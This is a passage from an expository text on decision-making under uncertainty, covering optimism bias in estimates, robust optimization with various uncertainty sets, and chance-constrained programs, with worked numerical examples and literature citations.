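The first term has expected value $g(\hat x)$, and the second has an expected value of at most $g^*$. On average, $G_n$ is therefore at least as large as the regret $g(\hat x) - g^*$. Repeating this with, say, 30 independent samples gives a mean $\bar G$ and a standard deviation $s$, and

$$\Bigl[\,0,\;\; \bar G + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{30}}\,\Bigr]$$

is an approximate confidence interval for the regret, with $t$ taken from Student's distribution. Using the same observations in both terms of $G_n$ keeps it from being negative and makes it less noisy. It doesn't remove the bias, as Shapiro notes, so a good decision can look poor if it has many close rivals. At least the error is on the safe side.

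Solving 30 problems can take a lot of computation. Bayraksan and Morton (2005), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved that one sample is enough in the limit of large sample size, provided that the analyst estimates the spread from the individual cost differences within it. This method can fail on a finite sample, as their own example shows. The decision $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and has cost $\xi x$, where $\xi$ is normal with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The worst possible choice is $x = 1$. But in 24% of samples of 50, the mean of $\xi$ is negative, so $x = 1$ looks optimal and the confidence interval for its regret shrinks to the single point zero. A nominal 90% interval therefore covers the true regret at most 76% of the time. Bayraksan and Morton also offer versions that use two samples, because both samples are misleading in this way only about 6% of the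 time. Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2017), in *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program*, construct bounds on $g^*$ that don't rely on the sample being large.

### Corrections without fresh data

*Cross-validation* uses the same data set for optimizing and testing. The analyst divides the data into $K$ parts, leaves out each part in turn, optimizes over the rest and tests the decision on the part left out. Each of these decisions is based on less data than the final one, so the estimate is too pessimistic. Leaving out a single observation at a time nearly removes this bias, but requires solving $n$ optimization problems.

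Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, replace the repeated solving with a formula. For a smooth problem without constraints and with a unique optimum, a second-order expansion of the cost gives

$$\text{disappointment} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(H^{-1}J\bigr).$$

$J$ is the covariance matrix of the cost's gradient at the optimum, which measures how much the slope varies between observations. $H$ is the curvature of the true cost at the optimum. For the newsvendor, the right-hand side is $(p-r)\,\gamma(1-\gamma)/(n f(x^*))$, where $f$ is the density of demand. With 20 days of sales, it equals 18.75, close to the exact value of 19.5. The criterion generalizes Akaike's, which statisticians use to compare models. Iyengar and colleagues extend it to problems with constraints and to several other ways of turning data into decisions.

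The formula requires only one solution, but it also requires a known cost function and some analysis of how the decision responds to the data. Even in the newsvendor problem, the vendor has to estimate the density of demand at the best order quantity. The formula cannot be used when the decision is a choice from a short list of separate options, because there is no gradient.

### Shrinking the estimates

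Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy does work for a list of options. Suppose that, before seeing any estimates, the decision maker expects the options' true values to be spread around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If an option's estimate $\hat v$ has a standard error of $\sigma$ and everything is normally distributed, the average true value given that estimate is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v - \mu).$$

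The formula pulls every estimate toward $\mu$, and pulls the noisier ones further. Suppose $\mu = 5$ and $\tau = 2$, option A has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 4, and option B has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 1. The formula reduces A's distance from the prior mean to a fifth, which gives an estimate of 6. It reduces B's distance to four fifths, which gives 7.4, so B is now the better choice.

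If the prior is right, the disappointment is zero on average. The shrunken value is the expected true value given the data, and the choice depends only on the data, so choosing the highest introduces no further error. Ben-Haim asks where the prior is supposed to come from. A wrong prior leaves some of the bias in place. In the example with three worthless options, a decision maker who expected true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would halve every estimate and still overvalue the winner by 0.42 on average.

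Smith and Winkler also use hierarchical models, in which the options' estimates help determine the prior. This is useful when there are many similar options. For companies that run many online experiments, Mudd and colleagues (2025) let the amount of shrinkage vary by experiment, which makes the results less sensitive to the choice of prior.

### Rare large losses

So far, the sample average has been unbiased for any fixed decision, and the bias has come from optimizing. Some objectives are biased before anyone optimizes. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, study the *entropic risk* of a loss $\ell$,

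$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\alpha \ell}\bigr],$$

which gives extra weight to large losses, and more so for larger $\alpha$. It is also the lowest premium at which an insurer with this attitude to risk would cover the loss. Replacing the expectation with a sample average makes $\rho$ too low on average, because the logarithm is concave: an average that is too low reduces the logarithm by more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it. Fresh test data have the same fault, and optimizing then adds the usual bias on top.

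The problem is worst when rare losses matter most. In one of Sadana and colleagues' examples, the losses follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4, and the correct premium is 2.74 for $\alpha = 1$ and 3.27 for $\alpha = 2$. Estimating the average of $e^{\alpha\ell}$ with a standard error of 10% takes about 190 observed losses for $\alpha = 1$ and about 20 billion for $\alpha = 2$. For $\alpha = 2$, most of the estimate's variance comes from losses of around 60, which no ordinary record contains. In their simulations, highly risk-averse insurers still underestimate the premium significantly with 500 losses on record.

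The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate a bias. It draws new samples from the data and measures how far the estimates fall short on average. It doesn't work well here because the new samples can't contain a loss larger than the largest on record. Sadana and colleagues instead fit a smooth distribution to the data, paying special attention to the tail, and draw the new samples from that. The accuracy of the correction is then limited by the accuracy of the fitted tail, where observations are fewest.

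### When a correction changes the decision

A correction that lowers every estimate equally doesn't change which option wins, and neither does shrinkage if the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior. If option A in the example above had a standard error of 1, like B, its estimate would shrink to 9 and it would still win. In such cases, the correction only improves the forecast of the winner's value. Berman and colleagues found in their simulations that choosing by the uncorrected ranking kept regret lowest, because it uses all the data to pick the winner. None of the corrections they tested was always best for predicting the winner's value. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and values it on another, did best when the options were similar, but leaving the estimate uncorrected did best when they were far apart.

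The correction can change the decision if it differs between the alternatives, as it did for A and B. It also differs between methods or settings. Iyengar and colleagues consider an investor with 40 assets and 100 observations, who has to decide how strongly to protect the portfolio against errors in the estimated distribution. Choosing by the uncorrected sample cost always leads to no protection, because the unprotected portfolio is by definition the one with the lowest sample cost. Five-fold cross-validation overstates the costs, whereas the Optimizer's Information Criterion tracks them closely enough to find the best setting. Sadana and colleagues report something similar for an insurer that chooses its level of protection by cross-validation. Uncorrected validation scores can lead the insurer to a contract with far more risk than necessary, while corrected scores lead to higher premiums.

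A correction also matters when the winner has to beat an option that was not part of the comparison. Suppose a company tests ten new versions of a web page with 25 observations each, and none is any better than the current page, whose performance it knows well. The best-looking version will appear 0.31 better on average. If switching costs the equivalent of 0.2, a company that relies on the uncorrected estimate will switch for no benefit. But as Berman and colleagues warn, removing the bias usually makes the estimate noisier, and the company may then fail to recognize a version worth adopting.

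## Uncertainty sets: protection against every error in a stated range

The set of parameter values that the decision maker specifies determines how much protection robust optimization gives and how large a safety margin it needs. A set that allows every coefficient to take its worst value at once requires a large safety margin. Much smaller sets protect almost as well if the errors are independent, but they can fail badly if the errors have a common cause.

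### The robust counterpart

Take a linear program that minimizes $c^Tx$ subject to $Ax \le b$. Its *uncertainty set* $U$ contains all the values of $(c,A,b)$ against which the decision maker wants protection. The *robust counterpart* is

$$\min_{x,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad c^Tx \le t,\;\; Ax \le b \quad\text{for all } (c,A,b)\in U.$$

The extra variable $t$ is the reported cost, and the true cost cannot exceed it as long as the data stay in the uncertainty set.

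Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski derive this formulation from three assumptions. All decisions are final before the data become known. The decision maker is responsible for the consequences only if the data lie in the set. The constraints are hard, so even a small violation is unacceptable when the data lie in the set. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski illustrate hard constraints with a chemical plant that separates raw materials into components and recombines them. The plant cannot use more of a component than it has extracted.

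Other versions of the method relax these assumptions. Adjustable decisions, described below, can be made after some of the data are known. A *globalized* robust counterpart also covers data outside the set, where it lets the violation of a constraint grow at most in proportion to the data's distance from the set. A chance constraint allows a small probability of violation.

An example from Ben-Tal and colleagues' book shows how protection can change a decision. A drug company can extract an active agent from either of two raw materials. Material I costs $100 per kilogram and contains 0.01 grams of the agent, and material II costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 grams. A gram of the agent costs $10,000 from material I and $9,995 from material II, so under the nominal plan the company buys only material II. But the content varies by up to 0.5% in material I and by up to 2% in material II. At the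 lowest contents, a gram costs about $10,050 from material I and $10,199 from material II, so under the robust plan the company buys only material I. The robust plan's projected profit is $8,295, compared with $8,820 for the nominal plan, but the nominal plan's profit drops to about $6,900 if material II has its lowest content. Buying a little extra of material II would also have protected the company, but at a higher cost than switching to material I.

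### The margin that each set requires

Consider a single constraint $\sum_j a_jx_j \le b$ with $n$ uncertain coefficients. Write each as $a_j = \bar a_j + d_j\zeta_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is the nominal value, $d_j$ is the largest possible error, and $\zeta_j$ is the actual error as a fraction of the largest. If $Z$ is the set of error vectors $\zeta$ to guard against, the constraint holds for all of them exactly when it holds for the worst:

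$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j + \max_{\zeta\in Z}\sum_j d_jx_j\zeta_j \;\le\; b.$$

The maximum is the safety margin. It depends on the decision through $y_j = d_j|x_j|$, the largest adverse change that the error in coefficient $j$ can make to that coefficient's term.

In the *box*, each $\zeta_j$ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, regardless of the others. The worst case puts every error at its harmful extreme, so the margin is $\sum_j y_j$. A. L. Soyster proposed this protection in 1973, in the first work on robust linear programming. Soyster assumed a separate uncertainty set for each column of the constraint matrix, which holds all the coefficients of one variable. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call this case extremely conservative, because it is equivalent to setting every coefficient in the matrix to its worst value. They instead define a set for each row, which can exclude cases where all the coefficients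 of a constraint take their worst values together.

Their preferred shape is the *ellipsoid*. In the scaled errors it can be a ball, $\sum_j\zeta_j^2 \le \Omega^2$, which allows a few large errors or many small ones but not many large ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin is

$$\Omega\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j y_j^2}.$$

The ball alone can require a larger margin than the box. Suppose one error can do up to 5 units of harm and fifty others can do up to 0.1 each. The box requires a margin of 10, while a ball with $\Omega = 3.03$ requires 15.3, because it includes errors three times as large as the coefficient allows. Intersecting the two sets removes these errors and reduces the margin to 7.0.

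The *budget* set, which Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced in 2004, keeps each $\zeta_j$ between −1 and 1 and requires $\sum_j|\zeta_j| \le \Gamma$. If $\Gamma$ is a whole number, the worst case puts $\Gamma$ of the errors at their extremes and leaves the rest at zero, so the margin is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest $y_j$. With $\Gamma = 0$ there is no protection, and with $\Gamma = n$ the set is the box.

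### Why the budget version stays linear

A square root makes the ellipsoidal version a conic quadratic program. Solvers handle such programs efficiently, but linear ones are easier still. The budget version looks harder at first, because the identity of the $\Gamma$ largest terms depends on the decision. For a given decision, however, the margin is the optimal value of a small linear program in $u_j = |\zeta_j|$:

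$$\max_u \sum_j y_ju_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j u_j \le \Gamma,\quad 0\le u_j\le 1.$$

Its dual is

$$\min_{p,q}\; \Gamma p + \sum_j q_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad p+q_j \ge y_j,\quad p,q_j\ge 0.$$

Any feasible values of the two problems satisfy

$$\sum_j y_ju_j \;\le\; \sum_j (p+q_j)u_j \;\le\; \Gamma p+\sum_j q_j,$$

so the dual never understates the margin. The two sides are equal if $p$ is the $\Gamma$-th largest $y_j$ and each $q_j$ is the amount, if any, by which $y_j$ exceeds $p$. The robust constraint therefore holds exactly when there are nonnegative numbers $p$ and $q_j$ for which

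$$\sum_j\bar a_jx_j + \Gamma p+\sum_j q_j \le b, \qquad p+q_j\ge d_jx_j, \qquad p+q_j\ge -d_jx_j.$$

The solver doesn't have to minimize over $p$ and $q$ in a separate step. If some values of $p$ and $q$ keep the left-hand side below $b$, the constraint also holds with the true margin, which is no larger than the margin those values give. Every expression is linear in $x$, $p$ and $q$, so protecting a constraint with $n$ uncertain coefficients adds $n+1$ variables and $2n$ constraints to the linear program. If some variables must be whole numbers, the problem remains a mixed-integer linear program, which can be hard to solve even without uncertainty.

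### How a small set can give a strong guarantee

So far the sets have involved no probabilities. But if the errors are random, a decision maker may want to know how often a protected constraint will fail. Suppose that the $\zeta_j$ are independent, average zero and lie between −1 and 1. Let $S=\sum_j d_jx_j\zeta_j$ be the total error and write $\|y\|$ for $\sqrt{\sum_j y_j^2}$. For any margin $t$ and any $\alpha>0$,

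$$P(S>t) \;\le\; e^{-\alpha t}\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{\alpha S} \;=\; e^{-\alpha t}\prod_j \mathbb{E}\,e^{\alpha d_jx_j\zeta_j} \;\le\; e^{-\alpha t+\alpha^2\|y\|^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because $e^{\alpha(S-t)}$ exceeds 1 whenever $S$ exceeds $t$. Independence turns the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which says that $\mathbb{E}\,e^{s\zeta}\le e^{s^2/2}$ for any $\zeta$ that averages zero and lies between −1 and 1. Choosing $\alpha = t/\|y\|^2$ and the ellipsoid's margin $t=\Omega\|y\|$ gives

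$$P(S>t)\le e^{-\Omega^2/2}.$$

A 1% bound on the probability of violation requires $\Omega = \sqrt{2\ln 100}\approx 3.03$, and a bound of one in a million requires $\Omega \approx 5.26$, regardless of the number of coefficients.

In *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021) derive the guarantees for many sets from one geometric quantity. If a ball of radius $\rho$ around zero fits inside the set, the probability of violation is at most $e^{-\rho^2/2}$. The condition $\sum_j|\zeta_j|\le\Gamma$ allows a ball of radius $\Gamma/\sqrt n$, so the bound for the budget set is $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$. The set's other condition, that no $\zeta_j$ exceeds 1 in size, doesn't weaken this bound, because the true errors always satisfy it.

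If the errors are also symmetric, meaning that each is as likely to be positive as negative by any given amount, Bertsimas and Sim's sharper bound applies. It is approximately

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma-1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

### One hundred coefficients

Suppose that a constraint has 100 coefficients with a nominal value of 1, each uncertain by 0.1, and that all the variables equal 1. The nominal total is 100, and every $y_j$ is 0.1. The box requires a margin of $100\times0.1 = 10$. For a violation bound of 1%, the ellipsoid requires $3.03\times\sqrt{100\times0.1^2} = 3.03$. With the sharper bound, the budget is $\Gamma = 1+2.33\times10\approx24.3$, so its margin is about 2.43. (With the simpler bound, the budget would be 30.3 and its margin 3.03, like the ellipsoid's. The advantage of the budget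 set in this example comes from the sharper bound and not from its shape.)

| Set | Margin | Failures if each error is independently +0.1 or −0.1 | Failures if all errors equal one value, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ellipsoid | 3.03 | 0.09% | 35% |
| Budget | 2.43 | 0.6% | 38% |

With independent errors, even the margin of 2.43 is more than enough. If each error is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 instead of always at one end of that range, the constraint fails about once in 90,000 cases. Information about the shape of the distribution allows a smaller margin. For symmetric errors that are no more likely to be large than small, the 2021 paper by Bertsimas and colleagues reports a bound with three times the exponent, which reduces the ellipsoid's margin from 3.03 to 1.75.

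The small sets work because the constraint depends only on the sum of the errors, in which independent errors largely cancel. They need not contain the errors that are likely to occur. If every error is +0.1 or −0.1, for example, the vector $\zeta$ always has length 10, so the ball, with a radius of only 3.03, contains none of the possible error vectors. The advantage grows with the number of coefficients. With 10,000 coefficients, the box still needs 10% of the nominal total, whereas the ellipsoid needs only 0.3%.

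The choice of uncertainty set can change a decision completely. In a portfolio example by Ben-Tal and colleagues, an investor can divide money between a bank account that pays 5% and 199 risky assets with higher average returns but wide ranges. Every risky asset returns less than the bank at the bottom of its range, so protecting against the whole box means putting all the money in the bank. Protecting only against the part of the box inside an ellipsoid spreads the money over many assets, for a return of 12.0% with at most a 0.5% chance of earning less. With the budget set and the simpler bound, the return is 10.1% under the same limit on risk. In simulations, the chance of falling short was about 10 times smaller than 0.5% for the ellipsoid and about 50 times smaller for the budget set, so both sets could have been smaller. The example assumes that returns are independent, but real assets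 often fall together.

### When the errors share a cause

Now suppose that the 100 coefficients all come from one badly calibrated instrument, so that every $\zeta_j$ equals the same number $\zeta$, uniform between −1 and 1. Each coefficient, taken alone, has the same distribution as in the independent case with uniform errors. But the errors no longer cancel, and the total error is $10\zeta$. The margin of 2.43 fails whenever $\zeta$ exceeds 0.243, which has probability

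$$\frac{1-0.243}{2}\approx 38\%.$$

Violations are also large. In the cases that fail, the total error averages about 6.2, so the typical shortfall is larger than the margin.

Without independence, the earlier proof fails at the step that splits the expectation into a product. Bertsimas and colleagues derive a weaker bound that doesn't need independence. For an ellipsoid, the exponent of the bound is divided by the number of coefficients, so with 100 coefficients a guarantee of at most a 1% chance of failure becomes one of $0.01^{1/100}$, or about 95%. Restoring the 1% guarantee would require a ball that contains the whole box. In this example, no better guarantee is possible without more information, because the common error could be +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and any margin below 10 would then fail half the time.

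Knowing that the errors are uncorrelated, a weaker condition than independence, is not enough either. For this case, Bertsimas and colleagues use an inequality that requires only the means and a limit on the covariances. In the example, it bounds the probability of violation by $1/(1+t^2)$ for a margin of $t$. Reducing this bound to 1% requires a margin of 9.95, almost as large as the box's margin.

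The remedy is to include the shared cause in the model. Writing $a_j = 1+0.1\,\zeta$, with the same $\zeta$ for every coefficient, replaces 100 uncertain quantities with one. Protecting against the full range of $\zeta$ requires a margin of 10, the same as the box. If $\zeta$ is known to be uniformly distributed, leaving out the top 1% of its values reduces the margin to 9.8. The guarantee holds again, but the margin is barely smaller than the box's because errors that move together don't cancel.

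There is more to gain when only part of the error is shared. Let

$$a_j = 1+0.05\,\zeta_0+0.05\,\zeta_j,$$

with 101 independent errors, of which $\zeta_0$ affects every coefficient and each $\zeta_j$ only one. The shared part can add 5 to the total, and each of the other errors can add 0.05. For a violation bound of 1%, the intersection of box and ellipsoid then requires

$$5+0.5\sqrt{3.03^2-1}\approx 6.43.$$

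A margin of 6.43 protects fully against the shared error and relies on cancellation only for the rest. With a margin of 2.43, the constraint would fail about 26% of the time if the errors are uniform. Each coefficient still varies by up to 0.1 either way, so the ranges alone are not enough to choose between margins of 2.43, 6.43 and 10.

### Decisions that can wait

The robust counterpart protects each constraint separately, so the decision has to satisfy every constraint in its own worst case, even if those worst cases cannot occur together. Suppose two depots have a combined demand of at most one truckload, but either could need the full truckload. A planner who has to stock the depots in advance needs two truckloads, but one is enough if the planner can wait until the demands are known.

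An *adjustable robust counterpart* allows for this. As in a two-stage stochastic program, some decisions come after some of the data, but they must now satisfy the constraints for every outcome in the set. The solver has to choose a *decision rule* $x(\zeta)$, which specifies in advance what to do in each case. Optimizing over all possible rules is usually too hard. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore restrict the choice to *affine* rules,

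$$x_j(\zeta) = q_j+r_j^T\zeta,$$

so that the solver has to find only the numbers $q_j$ and $r_j$. If the adjustable decisions have known coefficients, the constraints are still linear in the errors and the methods above apply. (If those coefficients are uncertain too, the constraints contain products of errors, which are harder to handle.) In a problem with many stages, each rule may use only the data available at its stage.

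For the depots, the affine rule of delivering exactly what each one demands is optimal. In other problems, affine rules can be no better than deciding in advance. Suppose that two machines can drift in either direction, by amounts that add up to at most 1, and that correcting a machine costs the size of its drift. Correcting the machines after seeing their drifts costs at most 1 in total. But an affine rule cannot rise in both directions from zero, so the best one sets aside a full unit for each machine, at a total cost of 2, the same as deciding in advance.

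Waiting lowers the guaranteed cost only if errors in different constraints are linked. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that if each constraint has its own uncertainty set and the feasible decisions are bounded, the robust optimum is no worse than the optimum for the worst possible data. In the depot example, if both demands could be a full truckload at once, even a planner who waits might need two truckloads.

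Treating a quantity as fixed when it isn't can also make a robust model needlessly strict, or even impossible to satisfy. For example, tomorrow's stock equals today's stock plus deliveries minus demand. If the modeler fixes both deliveries and tomorrow's stock in advance, this equation can't hold for two different demands. Since stock depends on deliveries and demand, the modeler should either let it vary with demand or substitute the equation into the other constraints. Similarly, instead of requiring supply to equal an uncertain demand, the modeler should usually require it to be at least as large.

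### Sets built from data

A decision maker who doesn't know the possible errors may try to derive them from past observations, for example by using the range over which each coefficient has varied. With $N$ independent observations from a continuous distribution, the next value falls within the observed range with probability $(N-1)/(N+1)$. With 300 observations that is 99.3% for one coefficient, but the chance that 100 independent coefficients all stay within their ranges is only about 51%. Raising it to 99% would take about 20,000 observations. A set can also protect a constraint without containing the data, as the ball of radius 3.03 showed.

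Statistical tests can produce smaller sets with a stated guarantee for a particular constraint. But Bertsimas and colleagues point out that the test's assumptions determine the shape of the set, and that the guarantee may not extend to constraints that were not used to calibrate the set. A set that contains the true data with high probability protects every constraint, but it can be prohibitively large.

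In an earlier survey, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) compared three sets on 300 months of returns for ten stock and bond indices. The ellipsoid's shape followed the covariances of the returns, so it reflected their tendency to move together. The budget set used the range of each return separately. The third, a *tail* set, contained average returns over groups of past months. With groups of 30 months, for example, the portfolio must not lose money on average over its worst 30 months. Because each month's returns are kept together, this set preserves any common movement in the data without modeling its cause.

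For comparison, Bertsimas and colleagues solved a stochastic program that found the exact minimum probability of loss for a required average return. On the original data, this probability was at most two or three percentage points lower than with the ellipsoid and tail sets. The budget portfolios were more cautious. Solving eight of the stochastic problems took 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust ones took less than ten minutes. When they then altered every return at random by up to 2%, at least one robust method beat the stochastic program at every level of return, and the budget portfolios hardly changed. But 2% is a large change when average monthly returns are around 1%, and the alterations were independent, so spreading money over several assets reduces their effect.

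Covariances can reveal a common cause, but they are hard to estimate. For 100 coefficients there are 5,050 variances and covariances, each with its own sampling error. A cause that happened to stay constant throughout the record cannot be detected from it. To account for such a cause, the decision maker has to know how the data arise, for example that all the measurements came from the same instrument.

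### The dispute over worst cases

Critics of robust optimization consider it too cautious because it gives up value to guard against combinations of errors that almost never occur. This objection applies most strongly to the box. If each of the 100 errors in the example is independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the chance that all of them are harmful at once is $2^{-100}$, or less than one in $10^{30}$. A planner who knows this distribution can use a margin much smaller than 10 with little risk.

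Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski reply that planners often don't know the distribution. The coefficients of PILOT4, the fragile linear program from the first section, describe one particular problem. They have true values that nobody knows exactly, so it may make no sense to speak of their distribution. Even when the data are random, estimating a general distribution of many quantities can take an unrealistic number of observations. Probabilities may also mean little for a decision made only once. Someone who plays a lottery hundreds of times can rely on long-run frequencies, but a worker who joins a pension fund once cannot.

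They also argue that caution is normal in engineering. After calculating how thick a bar must be, an engineer typically adds 30 to 50% for modeling errors and rare conditions. In robust optimization, a modeler can add a similar margin by enlarging the uncertainty set. A stochastic model has no such simple adjustment, because probabilities must add up to one, so making some outcomes more likely makes others less likely.

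The book accepts the criticism in part, because planners in communications, mass production and, to some extent, finance can rely on a probabilistic model, and ignoring it may lead to impractical decisions. A call center that serves thousands of people a day can reasonably plan for a small fraction of them to wait too long. The 2011 survey by Bertsimas and colleagues adds that robust solutions don't have to be overly cautious, since they are often close to stochastic ones, as in the survey's portfolio example.

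The reply is a convincing defense of the box, which needs only the range of each error. It is less convincing for the smaller sets, which avoid excessive caution by assuming that the errors are independent, because independence is a claim about their distribution. If nobody knows the distribution well enough to use a stochastic program, it is unclear why anyone should be confident that the errors are independent.

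Enlarging the safety margin can offset larger errors, but it may not be enough if the errors share a cause. If the errors in the example are 50% larger than expected but still independent, raising the margin of 2.43 by half, to about 3.64, restores the original guarantee. If the errors instead share one cause, the larger margin still fails 32% of the time. Full protection would require a margin about four times the original.

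## Chance constraints: allowing a small probability of failure

A planner who knows how the errors are distributed doesn't need an uncertainty set to choose a safety margin. The planner can decide how often a constraint may fail and calculate the margin for that failure rate. For random coefficients $a$ and a permitted failure probability $\varepsilon$, the *chance constraint* is

$$P(a^Tx \le b) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

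Chance constraints go back to *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958), a study of how to schedule heating oil production. Demand depends on the weather, and a stock large enough for every conceivable winter would be far too expensive, but one large enough for 99% of winters may be affordable.

An *individual* chance constraint limits the failure probability of one constraint, while a *joint* one requires that several constraints all hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If ten depots each run out of oil 1% of the time, independently, at least one runs out 9.6% of the time. A planner can limit this probability to 1% by allowing each depot only 0.1%, because the probability that at least one depot runs out is at most the sum of the separate probabilities.

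Dividing the probability this way is overly cautious if the failures coincide. If a single cold spell empties all ten depots at once, allowing each depot a 1% chance of running out is enough. With normally distributed demand, the division needlessly raises each depot's margin from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations. Unequal shares can help, but Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022) note in *Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constraints* that even the best shares can give a poor approximation.

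### The exact margin for normal errors

Suppose that the coefficients are jointly normal with means $\bar a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The total $a^Tx$ is then normal with mean $\bar a^Tx$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)=\sqrt{x^T\Sigma x}$, so

$$P(a^Tx\le b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\bar a^Tx}{\sigma(x)}\right).$$

Since $\Phi$ is increasing, this probability is at least $1-\varepsilon$ exactly when

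$$\bar a^Tx+\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(x)\le b.$$

The margin is a normal quantile times the standard deviation of the constraint. The quantile is 1.64 for a 5% limit on the probability of failure, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. For limits up to 50%, the constraint has the same convex form as the one for an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, and solvers handle it as efficiently.

The Stanford lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* apply this formula to a portfolio of ten assets. With no limit on losses, the best portfolio returns 10.66% on average but loses money 20.3% of the time. Limiting the chance of a loss to 5% lowers the average return to 7.51%. Dividing the money equally among the ten assets is worse than the 5% portfolio on both measures, with an average return of 3.41% and an 18.9% chance of a loss.

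### When the assumed distribution is wrong

In the earlier example, the constraint has 100 coefficients, each with a nominal value of 1, and all the variables equal 1. If the planner believes that the errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, then the total has a standard deviation of $0.05\times\sqrt{100}=0.5$. Limiting the probability of violation to 1% therefore requires a margin of $2.326\times0.5\approx1.16$, less than half of the 2.43 that the budget set required.

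If the true standard deviation is 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of 1 and the constraint fails with probability $1-\Phi(1.16)$, or about 12%. The error is now in a parameter of the distribution, and the solver treats the 0.05 as exact, just as it did the calories in a serving of bread. It also tends to choose decisions for which $\sigma(x)$ is underestimated, because they appear to need smaller margins.

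Other errors in the distribution can do as much harm. If every pair of errors has a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is $0.25\,(1+99\rho)$. A correlation of 0.03 nearly quadruples the variance, about the same effect as doubling every standard deviation. An error in the means is worse still. If every coefficient is 1% higher on average than the planner thinks, the total rises by 1 and the constraint fails 37% of the time.

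Stricter limits also depend more on the tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest. The Stanford slides call a 99.9% requirement meaningless unless the modeler is sure about the tails. For example, the total error might have the assumed standard deviation but follow Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values than the normal distribution. A margin calculated from the normal distribution to allow a 1% chance of failure would then allow 1.5%, and one calculated to allow 0.1% would allow 0.6%.

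### Why most other cases are hard

Solvers work best on *convex* problems, in which any weighted average of two feasible decisions is also feasible. Problems with chance constraints often lack this property. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021) gives an example with nine scenarios, in which two quantities must both cover uncertain requirements with a probability of at least 60%. Supplying 0.75 of the first and 1.25 of the second is enough with a probability of 66%, and supplying 0.5 and 1.5 is enough with a probability of 70%. Their average, 0.625 and 1.375, is enough with a probability of only 46%, because the two plans cover different groups of scenarios and the average falls just short in many of them.

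With a finite list of scenarios, a solver can use a yes-or-no variable for each one to mark whether the plan may fail in it. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of scenarios. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report tests on 36 staffing problems with 2,000 or 2,500 scenarios each. A solver using this direct formulation solved none within an hour, but a specialized algorithm solved all but two.

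Even checking whether a given decision satisfies a chance constraint can be difficult. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) points out that even when the coefficients are independent and uniformly distributed, no efficient method can calculate the failure probability to high accuracy in large problems, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt). The usual alternative is simulation. Estimating a failure probability of 1% with a standard error of a tenth of its size takes about 10,000 simulated cases, but for a probability of one in a million it takes about 100 million. Optimizing this way would require such an estimate for every decision the solver tests.

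Even a joint chance constraint is convex if only the right-hand sides are random and their joint density is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm is a concave function. András Prékopa proved this result, which covers the normal distribution and many uniform distributions. The probability of satisfying the constraints may still be hard to calculate.

### A convex substitute

Let $V=a^Tx-b$ be the amount by which the constraint is exceeded, which is negative when the constraint holds with slack. The chance constraint requires the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of $V$, called the *value-at-risk*, to be at most zero. For a continuous distribution, the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average of $V$ over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. In all of these cases $V$ is at least the value-at-risk, so their average is too, and a decision whose CVaR is at most zero also satisfies the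 chance constraint.

CVaR can also be derived as a bound on the failure probability. For any $t>0$, the quantity $\max(0,\,1+V/t)$ is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever the constraint fails. Its average is therefore at least the failure probability, and the chance constraint holds if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\max(0,\,V+t)\le \varepsilon t \quad\text{for some } t>0.$$

This is the condition that CVaR be at most zero. It is convex in $x$ and $t$ together, so the solver can choose both at once. Nemirovski and Shapiro proved that replacing $\max(0,1+V/t)$ with another convex function cannot give a tighter bound of this type. They credit the idea of using CVaR as a convex substitute to Rockafellar and Uryasev, whose *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* finds a low-CVaR portfolio and that portfolio's value-at-risk in a single calculation.

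With normal errors, the multiplier for a 1% limit rises from 2.33 to 2.67. The margin in the example therefore rises from 1.16 to 1.33, and the constraint fails 0.4% of the time instead of the permitted 1%. The excess caution can be more expensive when there are several constraints. In a Stanford example with ten random constraints that have to hold together 90% of the time, the CVaR solution satisfies them 96% of the time, for a revenue of 3.60. (The plan for average values has a revenue of 7.98 but satisfies them only 3% of the time.)

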